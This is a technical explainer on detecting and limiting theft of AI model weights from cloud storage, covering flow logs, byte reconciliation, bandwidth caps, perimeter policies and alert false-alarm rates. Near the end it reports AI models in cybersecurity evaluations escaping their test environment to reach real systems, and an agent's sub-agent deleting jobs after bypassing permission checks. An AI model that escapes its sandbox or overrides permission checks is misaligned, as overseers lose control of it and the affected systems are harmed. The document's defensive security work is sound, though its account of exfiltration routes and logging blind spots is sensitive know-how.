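Since June, customers have also been able to include a machine's tags and the next device on the traffic's route in each record, according to AWS's *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026). If a company tags every machine that holds weights, one query can add up the bytes those machines sent out and show which gateway the data went through. Previously, the company would have had to match the records against a separate list of machines.

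AWS sometimes runs out of internal capacity and fails to capture traffic. It then writes a record marked `SKIPDATA`, and AWS warns that one such record can represent many missing flows. An investigator should search for these records before treating a byte total as complete.

The counts in Google's flow logs are estimates. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* explains that Google samples packets at a rate that depends on how busy the physical host is, and that customers can't change this rate. Some configurations then keep only half the resulting log entries by default. Google scales up the counts to compensate.

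Sampling sounds like a serious weakness, but it barely affects a theft of this size. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, give an approximate formula for the error at 95% confidence:

**error in the packet count (%) ≈ 196 ÷ √(number of packets sampled)**

The error in the byte count is similar when packets are of similar size, as they should be in a bulk download. At 1,400 bytes per packet, 2 TB is about 1.4 billion packets. Sachs and Raz give the example of sampling one packet in a thousand on a host under massive load. At that rate, Google would capture 1.4 million packets, and the error would be about 0.16%, or 3 GB. For a small transfer of 10,000 packets (about 14 MB), however, the accuracy at the 99.9th percentile of hosts is only 46%.

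Google can label a flow with the name of the Google service at either end, but Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* says the name may be missing when a request takes longer than 60 seconds. Reading a whole 50 GB file might take that long, so an investigator who filters only by service name could miss it. Searching by address as well is safer.

### Counting from bills and usage reports

AWS records S3 transfers by the hour under codes that depend on the destination. These are the most useful for an investigation:

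| Code ending | Where the data went |
|---|---|
| `DataTransfer-Out-Bytes` | The internet |
| `C3DataTransfer-Out-Bytes` | Machines in the same region |
| `AWS-Out-Bytes` | Another AWS region |
| `CloudFront-Out-Bytes` | CloudFront, AWS's content-delivery network |

The investigator should measure the bytes transferred rather than the transfer charges, since AWS doesn't charge for transfers from S3 to machines in the same region or to CloudFront.

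Billing data is also slow. AWS's detailed cost and usage reports can break usage down by the hour, but AWS guarantees no more than one update a day, and the charges remain estimates until the monthly invoice. Services also report at different times. These figures are of little use for stopping a theft, though they can help measure one afterwards.

Adding up every line of a report can count the same data twice. AWS's *Understanding data transfer charges* explains that a transfer between two regions produces one line for the data leaving the first region and another for the data entering the second. Adding up only the outgoing lines avoids this. Google's flow logs can also lead to double counting, because either end of a connection can report it.

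### Reconciling two counts

Any one of these counters can reveal an unusual rise in traffic. Comparing two of them can reveal traffic that one has missed. This comparison is called reconciliation, and its simplest form sets a bucket's byte count against its read logs:

**unexplained bytes = bytes served by the bucket − bytes in the read logs**

Suppose that a bucket served 9.4 TB in one day, but the entries in its read log add up to only 7.3 TB:

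**9.4 TB − 7.3 TB = 2.1 TB**

The gap is about 5% larger than the 2 TB checkpoint. An investigator would expect a gap of this size if a thief had copied the checkpoint with a program that had to fetch some parts twice, and the log had failed to record the thief's reads.

But a legitimate read could leave the same gap. Suppose the 7.3 TB came from three serving machines that each loaded the model, plus 1.3 TB of evaluation work. If a fourth machine also loaded the model and its log entries were lost, about 2 TB would be unexplained. A legitimate copy of a checkpoint is the same size as a stolen one, so a match in size is weaker evidence of theft than it first appears.

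A gap of zero doesn't rule out theft either. When a thief uses a stolen credential, the read log normally records the requests like any others, so the stolen bytes appear in both totals and cancel out. This reconciliation tests only whether the read log is complete, and someone still has to examine the reads it contains.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

Lost log records could explain the 2.1 TB gap. Transferring 9.4 TB in 16 MiB parts takes about 560,000 requests, and 2.1 TB takes about 125,000, so scattered losses would have to remove 22% of the log. Losing one record in a thousand would explain only about 9 GB. An hour-long logging failure could explain the whole gap, and so could a checkpoint folder that the logging settings didn't cover. Comparing the counts hour by hour and folder by folder would help find either problem. CloudTrail entries with no byte figure are another possible cause.

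Two byte counts can disagree because their time windows don't match. If three machines together load 6 TB in an hour, a 21-minute difference between two clocks puts 2.1 TB in the wrong period. One report might also use UTC and another local time. Google Cloud's usage logs record when each request finished, so a long download that starts before midnight can be counted on the following day. The remedy is to repeat the comparison over a longer period, because a timing error should produce an opposite gap in the neighbouring hours, while missing records will not.

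Late delivery has a similar effect. Amazon's server access logs arrive well after the bucket counter's figures, so a comparison made too early will show a gap even if nothing is wrong. The company can use an early comparison as a warning, but should run it again before drawing conclusions.

**Retries and interrupted transfers.** A retry doesn't make the two counts differ if both include all the bytes from both attempts, but they may treat the interrupted attempt differently. Google Cloud notes that its service can retrieve more data from a bucket than it sends when a client cancels a request or a connection breaks. AWS bills for data already in transit when a client ends a transfer early, even if the client never receives it. With 16 MiB parts, a 2.1 TB difference would require at least 125,000 interrupted requests, which should be obvious from the client's error logs. Fewer would be enough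 if the program requested whole 50 GB files.

Some tools count in binary terabytes, which are about 10% larger than decimal ones. If the log total of 7.3 TB is in binary units, it equals 8.0 decimal TB, and the gap shrinks to 1.4 TB. It is best to subtract in bytes and convert the result afterwards.

The bucket count can also be too low, which could hide a real gap. AWS delivers its request metrics on a best-effort basis and says that the bill may include requests missing from them. A sensible routine is to use the per-minute metric for the first warning and the usage report for the final calculation.

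### Finding out where the extra bytes went

A third count can help to separate an innocent gap from a theft. Flow logs give the number of bytes that the company's own machines received from storage, which leads to a second formula:

**bytes sent elsewhere = bytes served by the bucket − bytes received by the company's machines**

This comparison doesn't need a read log. It also works when a thief uses a stolen credential and the log entries look normal, because it depends on who received the data rather than whose permission they used.

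The table lists four possible explanations for the extra 2.1 TB in the example. In this example, all legitimate readers are company machines in the bucket's region, and the bucket normally sends nothing to the internet.

| Count | Fourth serving machine loaded the model | Outside computer downloaded it | Another customer's machine in the region read it | Compromised company machine read it and sent it on |
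|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received by company machines | 9.4 TB | 7.3 TB | 7.3 TB | 9.4 TB |
| Sent from the bucket to the internet | 0 | 2.1 TB | 0 | 0 |
| Sent from the bucket to machines in the region | 9.4 TB | 7.3 TB | 9.4 TB | 9.4 TB |
| Sent out through the company's gateway | Normal | Normal | Normal | About 2 TB above normal, if it left that way |

The table lists another customer's read under the same-region code because AWS's description of that code doesn't limit it to the customer's own machines. A company with two AWS accounts can confirm this by using the second account to read a large test file stored in the first, then checking the usage report.

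Real totals won't agree this neatly. Packet headers add about 3% to the size of a bulk download, and some network counts include them while storage counts do not. On 9.4 TB, that could add more than 0.2 TB to the network count. The company should measure the normal difference between its counts during a quiet week and look for departures from it.

Even if the internet total clearly rises by 2.1 TB, a partner may have downloaded the data with permission. Confirming that requires a read log or another record of what the recipient was supposed to get.

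### Copies that stay inside the provider

Counters of internet traffic, and often flow logs, miss data copied to another customer's account at the same provider. The first remedy is to count bytes at the bucket. Azure's `Egress` figure includes traffic within Azure. AWS says the source bucket's `GetRequests` metric rises with each `CopyObject` operation, but its definition of `BytesDownloaded` is less clear about whether the copied bytes count. A company can find out by copying a file of known size between two of its own buckets and checking both metrics. It should repeat the test with the tools it uses for very large files, since they may copy in parts with a different operation.

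A rise in the number of bytes leaving the bucket doesn't show where they went, so the investigator then has to look for copy operations in the read log.

### Small excesses in heavy traffic

Microsoft reports 10 terabits per second for OpenAI's storage. At that rate, a full day's traffic is 108,000 TB. One stolen checkpoint would increase it by 0.002%, which is too little for any best-effort counter to detect.

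The remedy is to give the weights their own bucket and network path, separate from the training data. On Google Cloud, the weights should also have their own project, so that the regional totals cover nothing else. The machines that load the weights can sit behind a gateway that no other machines use. Each counter then measures only traffic to or from machines that hold weights.

The company can then set a budget for each path. On the path from the bucket to the serving machines, the budget is the number of planned loads times the size of the model. If the deployment system starts 20 machines in a day, they should read about 40 TB. One extra copy is only 5% of that total, but it would stand out in an hour when the system started no machines.

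The budget for the path from the serving machines to users can be much tighter. If the text service with a million users sends 300 GB a day, it averages 12.5 GB an hour, so an alarm at 50 GB an hour leaves room for busy periods. A thief sending data at 2 TB an hour would push the total past 50 GB within two minutes. If the metric took another five minutes to arrive, about 220 GB, or roughly a tenth of the checkpoint, would have left before anyone received a warning. A cap on outgoing bandwidth could reduce that amount further.

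Thresholds should be based on normal traffic rather than the full size of the stored file, because compression can shrink stolen weights. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size.

Budgets work less well for training data. Training jobs read it constantly, in amounts that change with each experiment, so a stolen 200 GB sample could fall well within a normal hour's variation. Read logs would be more informative, despite their cost. Putting the most sensitive datasets in a separate bucket helps with both methods, because that bucket will have a smaller log and less normal traffic.

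## The case for limiting transfers first

In the last example, about a tenth of the checkpoint had left the serving machines before anyone received a warning, and someone still had to read the warning and stop the transfer. People who favour limiting transfers first see this delay as the main problem. A bulk copy can finish while an alert sits unread, so they want the company to block or slow the copy. Logs are then secondary, and staff use them to check that the limits work and to investigate anything that gets past them.

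### How long a copy takes

The shortest possible time depends on the size of the files and the slowest link between the bucket and the thief:

**time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second**

The 2 TB example checkpoint takes about 4.4 hours to copy at 1 Gbit/s, 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and under 3 minutes at 100 Gbit/s. A good office connection runs at 1 Gbit/s, while a large rented machine in the same region as the bucket may reach 100 Gbit/s.

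Most records arrive too late to catch the faster copies in progress. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* says audit logs arrive within seconds, but a read early in the hour can take up to 75 minutes to appear in the hourly usage logs.

The table shows how much of the checkpoint a thief could copy before the first log record arrives. It assumes a delay of 10 seconds for Google's audit logs and 3 hours for server access logs, most of which AWS delivers within "a few hours".

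| Record | Delay | Copied at 1 Gbit/s | Copied at 10 Gbit/s | Copied at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google audit logs | 10 seconds | 1 GB | 13 GB | 125 GB |
| CloudTrail | 5 minutes | 38 GB | 375 GB | Everything |
| Google usage logs | 75 minutes at worst | 563 GB | Everything | Everything |
| S3 server access logs | 3 hours | 1.4 TB | Everything | Everything |
| AWS billing reports | 24 hours | Everything | Everything | Everything |

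Suppose someone then takes 30 minutes to read the alert, decide that it is real and revoke the credential. At 10 Gbit/s the copy takes 27 minutes, so the thief would have everything even if the alert were instant. At 1 Gbit/s, by the time the credential was revoked, the thief would have about 226 GB if the company relied on Google's audit logs and about 1.6 TB if it relied on S3 server access logs.

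Thirty minutes is fairly optimistic. In April, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models but not read the weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That is a respectable response, but a thief with a 10 Gbit/s connection could copy the example checkpoint three times in 90 minutes. The contractors had been able to reach one of the models for about two weeks.

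Software can respond faster than people. If a program revoked the credential one minute after Google's first audit entry arrived, a thief copying at 10 Gbit/s would get about 88 GB. But the program would sometimes act on a false alarm, and revoking the serving machines' credential could take the company's product offline. Companies may therefore hesitate to automate revocation for the principals that read the weights most often.

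### What a cap gains

A cap on outgoing bandwidth lengthens the copy instead of shortening the response. Spreading 2 TB over 30 days requires a cap of about 6.2 Mbit/s:

**16 trillion bits ÷ 2.592 million seconds ≈ 6.2 Mbit/s**

At that speed the thief gets 2.8 GB an hour. If the company relies on server access logs that arrive three hours late, then takes 30 minutes to respond, it loses about 10 GB, or half a percent of the checkpoint. Even if nobody looks at the alert for three days, the loss is about 200 GB. The best argument for limiting transfers first is that a cap lets the company stop most of a theft even with cheap, slow logs.

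The 30-day estimate is for a thief who copies the files at full size. In a 2024 study of how to secure model weights, the research organisation RAND advised companies to assume that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. The example checkpoint would then shrink to 500 GB and take a week to copy. Part of a model might also be dangerous, so RAND recommended setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. The cap would then have to be about 0.6 Mbit/s for the copy to take 30 days.

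RAND's own proposals were even stricter. It interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers a system could stop. At Security Level 3, which covers criminal groups and insiders, researchers could run any code on the weights inside a secure environment, as long as total output stayed below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. At Security Level 4, which covers most operations by state-backed groups, hardware such as low-bandwidth cables would limit total output across all connections to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights per year, so a full-size copy would take 20 years. At Security Level 5, no more than 50 GB a month could leave a completely isolated network, apart from approved transfers of the weights.

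Some of RAND's example limits need adjusting before anyone adopts them. One gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and suggests a limit of 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take out 600 GB a year, which is more than the whole example checkpoint at 4 bits per weight. Another limits a server's output to 400 KB an hour, which is about 100 bytes per second, not about 100 bits per second as RAND states.

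### The work a cap would block

The cap has to apply at a boundary that encloses both the bucket and the machines that use the weights. A cap between the two would block normal loading. If 20 serving machines each load the model once in a day, they need an average of 3.7 Gbit/s, which is 600 times the 30-day cap.

Most of the data a text service sends out is answers to users. The service with a million users sending 30 GB a day averages 2.8 Mbit/s, which fits under the 30-day cap if the peaks are not too high. At 300 GB a day, it would average 28 Mbit/s, which exceeds the cap. That company could instead turn the earlier alarm threshold of 50 GB an hour into a hard limit, and copying the checkpoint would then take at least 40 hours. A service that sends a terabyte of images a day would need a cap above 93 Mbit/s, which would let a thief copy the checkpoint in about two days.

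RAND's 5% limit is much harder to reconcile with a commercial service. For the example checkpoint, it allows 100 GB a year, or about 274 MB a day, which is enough for about 9,000 users at 30 KB of text each per day. A company could run many separate installations, each with its own copy and its own cap, but it would need about 110 to serve a million users. Together, they could send out more than five complete checkpoints a year without any of them exceeding its limit. Someone would have to add up the traffic across all the installations to notice a thief taking a little from each.

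Other legitimate work also requires moving complete copies of the weights, such as setting up a new data centre or adding a second cloud provider. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists its main models as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as directly, which presumably means moving weights between providers. RAND proposed that several people, including a senior executive, approve each such copy. The company would then lift the cap for that transfer and record it.

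Limits would probably disrupt researchers' work most. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gives users full access to the weights, so a company that adopted RAND's limits would have to replace many of its tools. The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it. Based on the arithmetic, both groups could be right about different systems, since a text-only service can operate under a low cap and a research cluster may not be able to.

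Caps also protect training data less well than they protect weights. A thief who gets 1% of the weights probably can't do much with them, but 1% of a 2 TB dataset is 20 GB of usable files, perhaps containing customers' data. Under the 30-day cap, a thief could take that much in about seven hours.

### Refusing the request

A cap on the company's gateway does not slow a download straight from the bucket to an outside computer, because that traffic never reaches the gateway. The company has to close the direct routes so that only the capped path is left. This requires perimeter policies, which block storage requests that cross a set boundary even when the credential is valid.

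The usual starting point is a private network path. The company creates an endpoint, which is a private entrance to the storage service from inside its own network, and sets the bucket to refuse reads that arrive any other way. It can add an organisation restriction, which refuses principals from outside the company's own group of cloud accounts. In an AWS bucket policy, the two rules might look like this (the identifiers are placeholders):

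```json
"Statement": [
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject*",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-example" }
    }
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject*",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::model-weights/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": { "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-example" }
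    }
  }
]
```

The first rule stops a stolen key or signed link from working on the thief's own computer. The second guards against permission mistakes, such as an engineer granting access to the wrong outside account.

Combining these into one rule with two conditions would be a serious error. AWS applies a rule only when all its conditions are met, so the combined rule would refuse only requests that fail both tests. A thief with an employee's credential would pass the organisation test and so could read the weights from anywhere.

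Neither rule stops a compromised machine inside the network from copying the weights to the thief's bucket. To prevent this, the company needs another organisation restriction that refuses writes to storage outside its own accounts.

Google's version of a perimeter, VPC Service Controls, surrounds whole projects. Google Cloud requires the bucket that receives usage logs to be inside the same perimeter as the bucket they describe, or logging fails. A company that puts a new perimeter around its weights but leaves the log bucket outside would therefore lose its byte counts. It should check that new log files are still arriving after any change to the perimeter.

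Alerts on refused requests also produce few false alarms. A thief's successful reads can look much like the company's own, so an alert on reads needs some way to tell them apart. But nobody should ever use a valid credential to request the weights from an outside address, so a single refused attempt justifies an alert. The record of that attempt can identify the credential, which the company can then revoke before any data has left. Some alerts will still have innocent causes, such as an engineer who forgot to connect to the company's network.

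The alarm works only if the provider records the refusal and someone checks the right log. Google Cloud records refusals in a separate type of log, called Policy Denied, so a search of the Data Access logs alone would miss them. Staff with the ordinary Logs Viewer role can read it. On AWS, the server access logs omit requests that a private endpoint's policy refused, and CloudTrail records them only if the company has turned on network activity events for S3. Putting the rule on the bucket as well is safer. The company can test the alarm by attempting a forbidden read itself.

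### What the AI companies have said

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had set preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. It reasoned that the large size of the weights helps the defender when outgoing traffic is slow. It expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected.

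The accompanying report from Anthropic described the limits as more experimental than its other security measures. Setting them had forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved detection. Caps have this advantage over alarms because an engineer can ignore an unexplained flow on a chart but has to account for it before setting a limit that might block it.

By February 2026, Anthropic had put bandwidth limits first in a list of ten notable controls and no longer called them preliminary. Their stated aim was to make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The list also included two perimeter policies. One prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's boundary, and the other rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even when the credentials are valid.

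None of these descriptions gives the size of the bandwidth limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. The August edition of the risk report again lists ten controls, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so the bandwidth limit may be among them. Anthropic says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

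The next step beyond a cap is an isolated network with no ordinary connection to the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one to two years, according to its safety roadmap. By 19 October, the company had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its inference systems (those that produce answers from a finished model) in isolated environments soon. Starting with inference makes sense because answers use little bandwidth and researchers need much more freedom.

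OpenAI's earlier post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, described a similar approach, in which network policies block outgoing connections by default and allow only approved paths. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI's protections for unreleased weights also included private network links and restrictions on outgoing traffic.

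OpenAI made its more recent changes in response to the danger of its own models reaching the internet, but they affect the same boundary. In August 2026, OpenAI said that after an incident involving Hugging Face it had paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff reviewed the workloads one by one before resuming them. SecurityWeek reported that programs running untrusted or model-written code now had to run in stronger sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI said the new standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. This supports the experts who told RAND that strict limits would be expensive, though OpenAI evidently thought the changes were worthwhile.

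Google DeepMind's 2025 proposal to give fewer people direct access to the weights complements a cap on transfers, because staff who never need to copy the weights won't need an exemption.

### When a barrier fails

People who favour read logs or byte counts reply that every barrier has exceptions, and that companies misconfigure them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among the work still to do. Even a well-run exception can leave time for more copying than was approved. An approved transfer of the example checkpoint takes 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, so if an engineer lifts the cap for eight hours, there is time for 17 more copies. A byte count would reveal any extra copies, and a read log would identify the principal that made them.

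The strongest recent evidence for this reply concerns AI models getting out of a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models in cybersecurity evaluations reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a third party had misconfigured the environment. The evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems, so the weights were not at risk. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified them by searching the transcripts of past evaluations in a review that began on 23 July. By then the barrier had been failing for at least 84 days.

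The same delay would defeat a bandwidth cap. In 84 days at 6.2 Mbit/s, a thief could copy 5.6 TB, nearly three times the size of the checkpoint. A cap only gives the company more time to notice the theft, so someone still needs to check a log or counter well within the 30 days.

Supporters of limits can answer that logging can have exceptions too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose use of AI was outside the company's logging and monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of its sub-agents deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but can't confirm it because there are no monitoring records. It has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permission checks.

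Companies can also look for broken barriers before a thief finds them. RAND recommended running software inside the protected environment that continually tries to contact the internet, so that a successful connection reveals the fault. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code where appropriate, for example to confirm that two machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic still can't. A company could test a weights bucket by scheduling reads from an outside address with a valid credential. A successful read would show that the perimeter is open, while a blocked read that triggers no alert would show that the alerting isn't working.

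## Can theft be told apart from ordinary use?

A refused request for the weights is easy to judge because nobody should be making one, but a successful request is much harder to judge. At an online shop, a program that reads the whole customer table stands out because the shop's software normally reads one record at a time. AI companies, however, read in bulk all day. A training job reads an entire dataset, sometimes several times, and every machine that serves a model loads the entire checkpoint. If 20 serving machines load the 2 TB example checkpoint on the day of a theft, the thief's copy is the twenty-first complete read of the same files.

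The size and completeness of a read are therefore weak evidence of theft by themselves. An investigator has to look at the circumstances of the read, such as who made it, from where, and whether anyone had planned it. How well that works depends partly on which differences between reads show up in the provider's log.

### What Google's logs can distinguish

In 2023 the cloud-security company Mitiga reported that Google Cloud's storage logs used the same event, "Object Get", for reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an outside server and viewing its metadata. In Mitiga's scenario, a thief who controls one of the victim's identities gives it permission to write to the thief's own organisation. The victim can see little of that grant, and the copy then appears in the victim's log as one of thousands or millions of "Object Get" events. Mitiga concluded that the logs were nearly impossible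 to use for forensic analysis.

That claim was too strong, at least for model weights. The log still recorded which identity had requested which files. The number of entries can also help distinguish a download from a metadata lookup. Looking up the metadata of a 40-file checkpoint takes about 40 requests, while downloading it in 16 MiB parts takes about 119,000. The count doesn't help if the program fetched each file in a single request, or if the files are small, as raw training data often is. In those cases, the byte counts in Google's usage logs can show whether the files were downloaded.

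A storage service can't distinguish reading a file from downloading it, because it sends the same bytes whether the client displays the file or saves it. Part of Mitiga's complaint was that the logs don't make this distinction. AWS's logs, which Mitiga held up as a better model, do record copies between buckets under a separate operation name, but their entries for reads don't show what the client did with the data either.

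Google told Mitiga that its logging could be improved for this kind of investigation, but that "we don't consider it a vulnerability". The two companies then worked out a list of measures, two of which are barriers. One is the VPC Service Controls perimeter. The other is organisation restriction headers, which a company's outbound proxy adds to each request so that Google refuses any request for another organisation's resources. The headers protect only traffic that passes through the proxy, so the company also needs firewall rules that force traffic through it. For customers with neither barrier, the companies recommended looking for reads and listings at unusual times, from unusual identities or addresses, or in unusual numbers. They also recommended removing read permissions that people don't need. Google's main response to a gap in its logs was to limit transfers, which gives some support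 to people who would put limits first.

Google Cloud now documents a `destination` field for rewrite operations, so a copy that the storage service makes itself no longer has to look like an ordinary read. This settles the most important part of Mitiga's complaint. The field contains the bucket's name but not its owner, so the company needs an up-to-date list of its own buckets to compare it with. If the destination belongs to the thief, the victim should expect to see the entry for the read but not the write, because Google keeps each project's audit entries with that project.

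Other reads remain ambiguous. If a program downloads a file and then uploads it somewhere else, the log entry for the read doesn't show where the file went. Logs also still put requests for data and requests for metadata in the same class. A company can find out what its own logs would show by copying a test file to a second organisation that it controls, once with each tool its staff use.

### Signals of theft

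Since the log entry for a stolen file may look normal, detection rules mostly compare a read with what usually happens in the bucket. Each of these signals can also have an innocent cause:

| Signal | Records needed | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A principal that is new to the bucket | Read log with some weeks of history | A new employee or a renamed service account |
| An unusual network or tool | Read log | A data migration or a partner's download |
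| A listing followed by reads of everything listed | Read log that includes listings | A backup, or a training job starting up |
| A read with no matching job in the scheduler | Read log and scheduler records | An engineer debugging by hand |
| A permission change shortly before the read | Management events | A new project |

A new principal is a good signal when the stolen credential belongs to someone who has never worked with the weights, such as an accountant or a web developer. It doesn't help if the thief has the serving machines' own credential. In that case the network address may be more useful, because requests made with that credential should come only from serving machines.

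Listing is informative because a thief often has to find out what a bucket contains, while a serving machine usually has the location of its model in its configuration. The reads that follow can also help, because a serving machine needs only one version of one model. A principal that lists the bucket and then reads four old versions as well as the current one is probably making an archive, which could be a legitimate backup or a thief's copy.

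A company can search its management events for any new permission granted on the weights bucket in, say, the week before a suspicious read. Finding none is only weak evidence against theft, since many thefts need no new permission.

The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines, and its records are the only ones in the table that show what the company intended. For each group of reads, the company looks for a job that was running at that time, on that machine, with approval to load that model. Any reads without a matching job need an explanation. The custom labels on Google's requests make the matching quicker, but the final check should use the scheduler's records.

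### Published rules

Several security companies publish rules based on these signals. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious ML Model Download* covers audit logs from AWS, Azure and Google. It builds a 30-day baseline of which identities read model files, then raises an alert when an identity that doesn't typically use them reads one. The basic alert has the lowest severity, "informational", and a variation for identities with no recent history of reading model files has medium severity. An auditor who checks the weights every quarter could look new each time because the baseline covers only 30 days, so a company using the rule may need to list such people as exceptions.

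Elastic's *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* rule runs every five minutes and raises a medium-severity alert the first time someone uses the AzCopy tool with a signed link to read from a particular storage account. Analysts following its investigation guide add up the response sizes, group the reads by link and address, and check whether the same source had listed the account's contents. They also look for a recently issued link or a recent use of the account key, which could explain how a thief got access.

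Elastic warns that backups, migrations, automated pipelines and partners all use AzCopy with signed links legitimately. Elastic's rule would also miss large checkpoints downloaded through ranged reads, because its query accepts only responses with status 200 and ranged reads normally return 206. A company should test the rule by downloading one of its own checkpoint files and, if no alert appears, add 206 to the query. It should also consider tracking new addresses and links as well as new accounts, because the rule no longer treats an account as new once staff have used it with AzCopy.

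Amazon's GuardDuty uses a broader baseline. Its machine-learning model compares each request with past activity, including the user, location, bucket, request type and number of requests. It reports suspicious reads as possible exfiltration. A harmless change can also look abnormal against this kind of baseline. If engineers halve the size of the parts their software downloads checkpoints in, it makes twice as many requests for the same amount of data.

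Elastic has also published rules for detecting the steps that often come before a large theft. They flag a long-term AWS key used from a new address, one access token used from several addresses, and a credential used for the first time to request its own identity from AWS. People with a stolen key often make this request, while the company's own software usually doesn't need to. These rules can therefore give a warning before anyone reads the weights.

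Palo Alto Networks and Elastic give no error rates for their rules. A general figure would be of limited use, because false alarms depend on how often a company hires people, moves data and changes its tools. A company can measure its own rate by running a rule over old logs and counting the alerts. If the rule raises no alerts on three months of logs containing 30,000 reads, the company can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.01% (3 ÷ 30,000), provided that its habits don't change. To estimate how often the rule misses thefts, staff have to stage some. If it catches 20 out of 20, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 86% of similar thefts.

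### One real alert in 6,000

Even a rule with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when thefts are rare. Suppose a company legitimately loads a complete checkpoint 10,000 times a month, and one theft happens in five years. A rule that catches every theft but raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate loads would raise about 6,000 false alarms in that time and one correct alarm.

**legitimate reads = 10,000 × 60 months = 600,000**

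**false alarms = 1% of 600,000 = 6,000**

**share of alerts that are real = 1 ÷ (6,000 + 1) ≈ 1 in 6,000**

The rule correctly classifies 99% of legitimate reads, but an analyst should still start by assuming that any alert is almost certainly false. If the rule had only a 50% chance of catching the theft, the share of alerts that are real would fall to about 1 in 12,000.

The rule produces 100 alerts a month, which would take a manageable 50 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Elastic reports that its own security team used AI agents to cut the time per alert from 30 minutes to under 3, which would reduce the total to about 5 hours. The greater danger is that by the time of the theft, the people reviewing alerts may have closed thousands of harmless ones and will expect the next to be harmless too.

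For one alert in ten to be real, the rule could raise only nine false alarms in five years, a rate of 0.0015%. No single signal in the table is likely to have a false alarm rate that low in a company where people change jobs and projects.

Requiring two signals before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if the signals were independent. If each signal raises a false alarm on 1% of reads, two independent signals would both do so on 0.01%, or 60 reads in five years. In practice, signals overlap. A new researcher with a new laptop is a new principal on an unfamiliar machine, perhaps with a permission granted that morning. If half of the reads that falsely trigger one signal also trigger the other, 3,000 false alarms remain over the same period.

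### Approved jobs and decoy files

Matching reads to approved jobs uses different information from the other signals, so it can remove many of their false alarms. If the scheduler's records account for 99% of legitimate reads, the other 1% still come to 6,000 in five years, so an alert on every unmatched read would be no better than the original rule. False alarms fall when the system alerts only on reads that trigger the rule and also have no matching job.

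The benefit depends on how often the unmatched reads trigger the rule. If they trigger it no more often than other reads, 60 false alarms remain. But reads outside the scheduler come mostly from people doing unusual things by hand, so 10% of them might well trigger the rule, leaving 600 false alarms.

| Method | False alarms in five years | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 6,000 | 1 in 6,001 |
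| 99% of reads matched, rule reacts to 1% of the rest | 60 | 1 in 61 |
| 99% of reads matched, rule reacts to 10% of the rest | 600 | 1 in 601 |
| 99.9% of reads matched, rule reacts to 10% of the rest | 60 | 1 in 61 |
| Decoy file that staff open by accident once a year | 5 | 1 in 6 |

These figures assume that the theft triggers the alert in every case. The fourth row shows why the scheduler's records are worth improving. A company could require engineers to open a short job before reading a checkpoint by hand, which takes them a minute and gives the investigator a name and a reason for the read. The scheduler could also issue a separate short-lived credential for each job, so that the principal in the read log identifies the job directly.

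A thief who controls a serving machine may read the weights during an approved job, and those reads will match the job. To catch this, the company can compare the number of bytes read with the job's plan. If a machine should load a 2 TB model once but reads 4 TB, the extra 2 TB needs an explanation. If the thief copies the files that the job has already loaded, the bucket's records will show nothing unusual, and the company has to rely on the count of bytes leaving the machine.

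A decoy is a file that no job has any reason to read, such as a fake checkpoint with a believable name and size. Legitimate reads almost never touch it, which is why it does so well in the table. Staff should exclude the decoy from backups and automatic scans, and set an alert for any read of its contents.

A decoy works only if the thief takes it. Someone who copies the whole bucket will, but someone who wants one particular model may not. If thieves take the decoy half the time, the share of alerts that are real falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 11, and half of all thefts cause no alert. The absence of an alert is therefore poor evidence that nothing has been stolen. A decoy is still worth adding because it takes little effort, especially for training data, where thieves may copy whole folders and few other signals work well.

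### Automated triage at Hugging Face

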